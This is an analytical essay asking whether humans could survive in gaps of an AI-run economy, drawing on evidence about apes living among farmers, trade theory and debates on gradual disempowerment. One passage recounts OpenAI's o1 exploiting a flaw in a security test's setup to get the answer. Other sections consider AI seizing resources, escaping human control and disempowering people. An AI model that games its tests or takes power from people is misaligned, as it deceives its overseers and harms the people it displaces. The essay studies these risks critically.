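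## Whether humans could live in the gaps of an economy run by AI

Humans might survive in any parts of the world that advanced AI systems had no use for, much as some chimpanzees in Sierra Leone live around swamps that people leave uncultivated. The comparisons below between apes and humans are inferences from evidence about apes on farmland, unless they are attributed to a named writer. They assume that AI systems run most of the economy and are better than people at most of the tasks that confer power.

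Five conditions seem to help apes persist among people:

| Condition | Where apes had it | Where apes lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that people leave unused | Swamps in Sierra Leone | Land in Sabah that companies cleared for oil palm |
| People who seldom kill apes | Bossou | Mabi-Yaya, where hunters nearly wiped out the chimpanzees |
| Change slow enough to learn from | Sebitoli, where chimpanzees took to raiding maize at night | Bulindi, when steel traps caught at least five chimpanzees in a few years |
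| Enough survivors in contact to breed | Probably the communities between Budongo and Bugoma | Bossou, where no new females arrived |
| Outside protectors | Bulindi since 2015 | Bulindi before 2015 |

Humans could meet four of the five conditions and still not survive, because doing well on one can't make up for doing badly on another. The people living near the chimpanzees at Bossou were devoted to them, but isolation still ruined the chimpanzee community.

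### Energy and land

AI systems need electricity, cooling, computer chips and land for buildings. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection is based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). Large AI sites, 93 of them, alone have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

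The 1,000 terawatt-hours would be about 3% of the electricity the world generates today, so AI is not close to crowding people out. The pressure is greater in some places, and the IEA warned of strain on power grids and equipment supplies. People still decide whether to build these data centres, so the figure measures how much electricity AI's owners want and is not evidence that AI systems are taking it for themselves.

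But an unused margin can disappear quickly. If data centres kept doubling their electricity use every four years after 2030, they would need about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly what the whole world generates now. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and shortages of power or equipment could end the growth much sooner.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the claim, made by some people who want faster AI development, that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much more to offer. If AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would lose it only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone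 who would like it. Yudkowsky argues that AI, likewise, would not spare the sunlight just because the loss would be small.

The reply defeats the argument from size, but the same numbers give some reason for hope. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more sunlight than the food contains. Because humans need so little of the available energy, an AI with even a slight preference for human survival might leave them enough. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about humans could keep them alive, but he thinks developers do not know how to make one care.

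The ape evidence is a reason to doubt that a slight preference among AI systems for human survival would be enough to protect humans. Many people would like chimpanzees to survive, and leaving them their remaining forest would cost a tiny share of the world's income. The western chimpanzee still declined steeply, partly because the people who cleared forest or hunted were mostly not the people who wanted chimpanzees to survive. Similarly, if some AI systems cared about humans, that would not restrain the others.

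Yudkowsky expects AI to want so much because he thinks companies will keep building systems that pursue goals harder, since such systems earn more. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. His main example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a security test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

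The example shows that training on hard problems can make an AI persistent, including in ways that a test's designers did not foresee. But people had set o1 its task, and the test ended when it had the answer. An AI would want all the sunlight only if it had a goal with no such end point, and the example does not show that training produces one.

### When trade pays and when taking pays more

Humans might not have to rely on leftovers if they could sell AI something. In the 19th century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky rejects it as a source of safety, but illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

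| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia spends eight hours making 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it nine hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours. A hot dog takes as long to make as 2.25 buns in Freedonia and 1.5 buns in Sylvania, so both save time by trading at two buns per hot dog.

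Humans could still have work in an economy run by AI, because computing power that AI spends on one job is not available for another. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which this happens. When AI with the skills of an average person enters a market of 14 humans, all 14 keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90 units, and coordinators' fall by 46%. In the model, humans stay employed as long as they are cheap enough compared with AI and their jobs pay more than their alternatives.

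That last requirement matters because people have to eat. Comparative advantage guarantees a price at which trade helps both sides, but that price may be too low to live on. The essay *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concedes this point but argues that humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses, because people differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, because fewer owners found the work horses could still do worth the cost of feeding them.

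Taking can also yield more than trading. In an invented addition to Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia could seize Sylvania's factories and staff them with robots that cost almost nothing to copy. Robots as fast as Freedonia's workers would make 75 hot dogs in the 45 hours that Sylvania's workers need to make 45, and Freedonia could keep them all. By trading, it gets only 15 hot dogs and gives up 30 buns. Whether seizure is worthwhile then depends on how much Freedonia would lose in the attempt, so humans' ability to resist could protect them more than their skill as workers.

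*Comparative Advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that Ricardo's principle compares trading with being left alone, not with killing the other party and taking what they have. Yudkowsky cites the European colonisation of the Americas, where the land was worth more to the colonists than the inhabitants' labour. The discussion rejects the idea that colonists and Native Americans seldom traded. But Native Americans still lost most of their land, so a stronger party can trade with a weaker one for generations and still dispossess it.

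### Ants, macaques and the ability to bargain

Grace (2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what a job is or promise to pay for it. People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes cite this lack of trade, but she argues that ants could do useful work, such as clearing pipes or cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth around $3 in sugar, and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. Even an agreement that ants leave a house and humans don't kill them would be valuable to both sides.

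Grace's argument fits apes well too. A farmer at Bulindi might gladly give the chimpanzees some mangoes if they left the sugar cane alone, but has no way to propose this to them. Instead, the conservation project makes its agreements with the people who own the forest. AI can already communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply between AI and humans.

The temple macaques in Indonesia that swap stolen phones for food are a partial exception. They can get food this way because they hold something people want back and both sides understand the exchange. They only return what they stole, so their bargaining power comes from the ability to cause a loss. Humans would have much more bargaining power of this kind while they controlled power stations and chip factories, and less once AI systems could run and defend these without human help.

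Grace expects AI eventually to do everything humans can, and thinks humans might then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She suggests that humans might keep some niche uses for a while, but does not conclude that they would be safe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies one niche use, in which people remain valuable as the final checkers of AI work because unchecked mistakes can create legal liability. But it describes human advantages as shrinking and calls this kind of advantage "strictly provisional".

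Trade could therefore help humans during a transition, perhaps a long one. But it is a weak basis for lasting safety, because AI systems would have less reason to buy human work just as they became more able to take human resources.

### Snares, surveillance and the air

In the viability models, losing an extra 1% or 2% of orangutans a year puts a population into long-term decline. Humans could survive heavier losses. There are more than eight billion people, and their number is growing by slightly less than 1% a year. If AI caused the deaths of an extra 1% of people every year, the population would stop growing or shrink slowly. Humanity could therefore survive a catastrophe that caused more than 80 million extra deaths a year, which is more than the number of people who now die from all causes.

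A snare set for pigs can catch a chimpanzee. AI could similarly kill people without meaning to, for example by cutting off a town's water or power while pursuing some other goal. Apes have some protection from unintended harm because they need many of the same things as people. People who live beside a forest usually want clean streams, soil that holds water and breathable air, so they have some reason not to destroy them.

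AI may need no living environment at all, and data centres already depend on one only weakly. Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, with natural gas supplying about 60% of their electricity in the United States and coal supplying nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. People make those choices and will suffer from the warming, so an AI economy without people in charge could tolerate much greater damage. But machines that need no soil or rain could operate in deserts or in space, where they would compete with humans for fewer resources.

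AI could also watch humans far more closely than farmers watch apes. Chimpanzees at Sebitoli feed in the maize at night because guards make few patrols, and farmers at Budongo often miss raids by small groups. Humans trying to live unnoticed beside AI could not count on such lapses, since cameras and satellites can operate all night and software can examine every image. Close observation could also save lives if the AI aimed to avoid harm. A steel trap catches baboons and chimpanzees alike, whereas a machine that recognised people could stop in time. The outcome for humans would therefore depend more on the AI's goals and less on the kind of carelessness that now lets some apes go unnoticed.

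### Losing influence a little at a time

Apes can adjust to some changes if they come slowly and the first mistakes are not fatal. Humans have an advantage because they can foresee a danger, read about it and pass laws before it arrives. Whether this advantage is enough depends on how fast AI changes the economy and whether people recognise what they are losing.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any sudden seizure of power. Economies, cultures and states now depend on people's work and thinking, which gives people influence over them. As AI replaces that work, employers need fewer workers, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and governments rely less on their citizens. Losing influence in one area can make it harder to resist losing it in another. For example,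 people with little income find it harder to influence politics.

Competition could drive the process even if most people disliked it. Suppose two companies use equally good AI systems, but one requires a person to approve every major decision, which takes a day. If the other decides in minutes and makes few serious errors, it will tend to win customers. The first company may then drop the approvals, even though its managers would have preferred that both companies require them.

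*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests how this might begin before AI works alone. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working without them. If the assistants also shift the results away from what their users value, economically important work could drift from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments that live on taxes from AI would, like those that live on oil money, have little incentive to look after their people. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on public services. They are better examples of how people can live comfortably with little say in government. Norway,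 which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that institutions built beforehand can keep a government responsive.

### The critics of gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of AI concentrating power, disputes the economic part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that people will still own companies, land and machines even if nobody earns a wage. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income will go to owners, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments could tax those wages. AI could also invest on behalf of its owners, so they would not need to understand the new economy to keep their share of it.

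Davidson accepts that this income might go to very few people, so his objection offers little reassurance to those who own no shares. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either AI that does not serve the people it is supposed to serve or a small group of humans gaining most of the power. He guesses that these outcomes are about ten times more likely than one in which all humans lose power even though developers have worked out how to make AI do what people intend.

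Ownership also protects people only while somebody enforces it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Human owners of an AI economy could end up in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect, because English and French kings lost power partly through force, and two of them were executed.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as deciding everything and leave out organised resistance. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence might strike, vote for restrictions or turn against AI altogether, and these reactions could begin well before the most capable systems arrive.

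Another important difference between humans and apes is that humans can organise resistance. The Bulindi chimpanzees could not campaign against the paving of their road. But human resistance might fail, and conflict between people could speed up the transfer of power to AI if each side relied more on AI to defeat the other.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to see what is going wrong and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This is less reassuring when change is fast, as it was for the Bulindi chimpanzees, who were still learning to eat maize when most of their forest had gone. AI is also expanding quickly, with data centres on course to double their electricity use in about four years. Electricity use measures investment more directly than AI's ability, but its growth shows that a government may have little time between noticing a change and facing one twice the size.

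Losses can also come late, as at Bossou, where the number of chimpanzees held steady for about 25 years after females stopped joining the group. By analogy, people might keep their incomes, elections and job titles for years after losing the skills or institutions they would need to take back control. If so, it could be too late to respond by the time the problem looked urgent.

### Eight billion people in contact

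Humans are much better placed than apes to have enough survivors in contact with one another. If 99.99% of people died, more than 800,000 would remain, about as many as there are great apes today. People can also travel between continents to find a partner, while an orangutan may struggle to cross a few kilometres of oil palm to find one.

Low birth rates alone would shrink the human population slowly. At an average of 1.5 children per woman, each generation is a little under 30% smaller than the one before. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the world would still have nearly 300 million people. AI could lower birth rates further, for example if many people came to prefer artificial companions, but cultures differ, and groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population.

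The greater weakness is that contact between human populations now depends on ships, aircraft, fuel and communications. If AI systems ran these and then stopped serving people, a large population could quickly split into small, isolated groups. A few thousand people on an island could last for many generations if they could feed themselves, but residents of a large city could not last many weeks without deliveries. The number of people alive is therefore a poor measure of how many could survive without an economy that AI controlled.

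### Protectors and rights

Apes have protection because some humans take their side, and donors and governments can influence other people in ways that apes cannot. The equivalent for humans would be AI systems that defended human interests against other AI systems. No outside party would fund this protection, so it would last only if those systems stayed committed to it and had enough power to provide it.

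Because people design AI, they could try in advance to make it value human life. If they succeeded, most of the other conditions would also be more likely to hold, because such an AI would leave people resources and avoid killing them. If they failed, humans could have fewer defenders than apes have now.

Humans also start with laws, property and votes, which are real advantages, and apes have nothing comparable. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote matters only if officials can carry out the result. Indonesian law protects orangutans, yet very few reported crimes against them have led to a court case. Humans' legal rights could similarly remain in law after nobody could enforce them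 against AI.

### Rats, pigeons and sea cows

Apes are only one possible comparison, and other animals can suggest different futures. Brown rats and city pigeons live in enormous numbers among people who often try to get rid of them. Some macaques also do well in towns and temples. At the other extreme, hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cows, huge plant-eating mammals of the North Pacific, within about 27 years of Europeans first describing them in 1741. Moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within a couple of centuries after people arrived.

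Breeding speed explains part of the difference. A female rat can breed at a few months old and raise several large litters a year, so a rat population can recover from a poisoning campaign within months. Macaques typically have their first infant at around four years old and another every year or two. Sea cows and moas seem to have bred slowly. Humans also mature late, but without contraception they have children about three years apart on average, much closer together than great apes do. Humans can therefore recover from losses faster than great apes, but far more slowly than rats.

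Diet explains another part, and humans seem closer to rats than to apes in this respect. Humans can live on a wide range of foods in almost any climate, and they can change how they live much faster than any ape.

Rats and pigeons thrive in human towns because they find spilled grain, waste food, warm buildings and few predators there. An economy run by AI for its own purposes would produce electricity, waste heat and old computer parts, but not food. Humans would benefit from living beside it only if AI chose to provide for them or left them enough land to provide for themselves. The success of rats is therefore weak evidence that humans would do well, even though humans are at least as adaptable.

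Each comparison also covers only part of the problem. Sea cows show how quickly a stronger species can wipe out a useful, slow-breeding animal, and horses show what can happen when it no longer needs an animal's work. Apes are most informative about living on land that someone else controls and wants for other purposes. None of these animals could negotiate or helped design the species that came to dominate it, so counting animal successes and failures cannot give the probability that humans would survive.

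### Survival, wellbeing and control

Humans could survive alongside AI without living well or being in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes and argues that humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence).

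Apes already live in some of these combinations:

| Situation | Ape example | Possible human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Alive and partly free, but often harmed | Sebitoli, where 36% of recognised chimpanzees had snare injuries | People farming land that AI has not yet taken |
| Alive and well fed, with little control | Orangutans in zoos | People living on payments from an AI-run state |
| Alive, well off and in control | None among people | People directing AI that reliably serves them |

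People would disagree about which of the first two lives is better. Someone might prefer a secure income and good medical care to hard work on poor land, even if AI made every large decision. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI truly served human interests, because people are often selfish and incompetent. But people who had handed over control might have no remedy if the AI turned out not to serve their interests.

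*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain influence. After that point, a population could still grow, eat well and live long lives. Counting people would then be as poor a guide to their future as counting nests is for orangutans that have stopped raising young.
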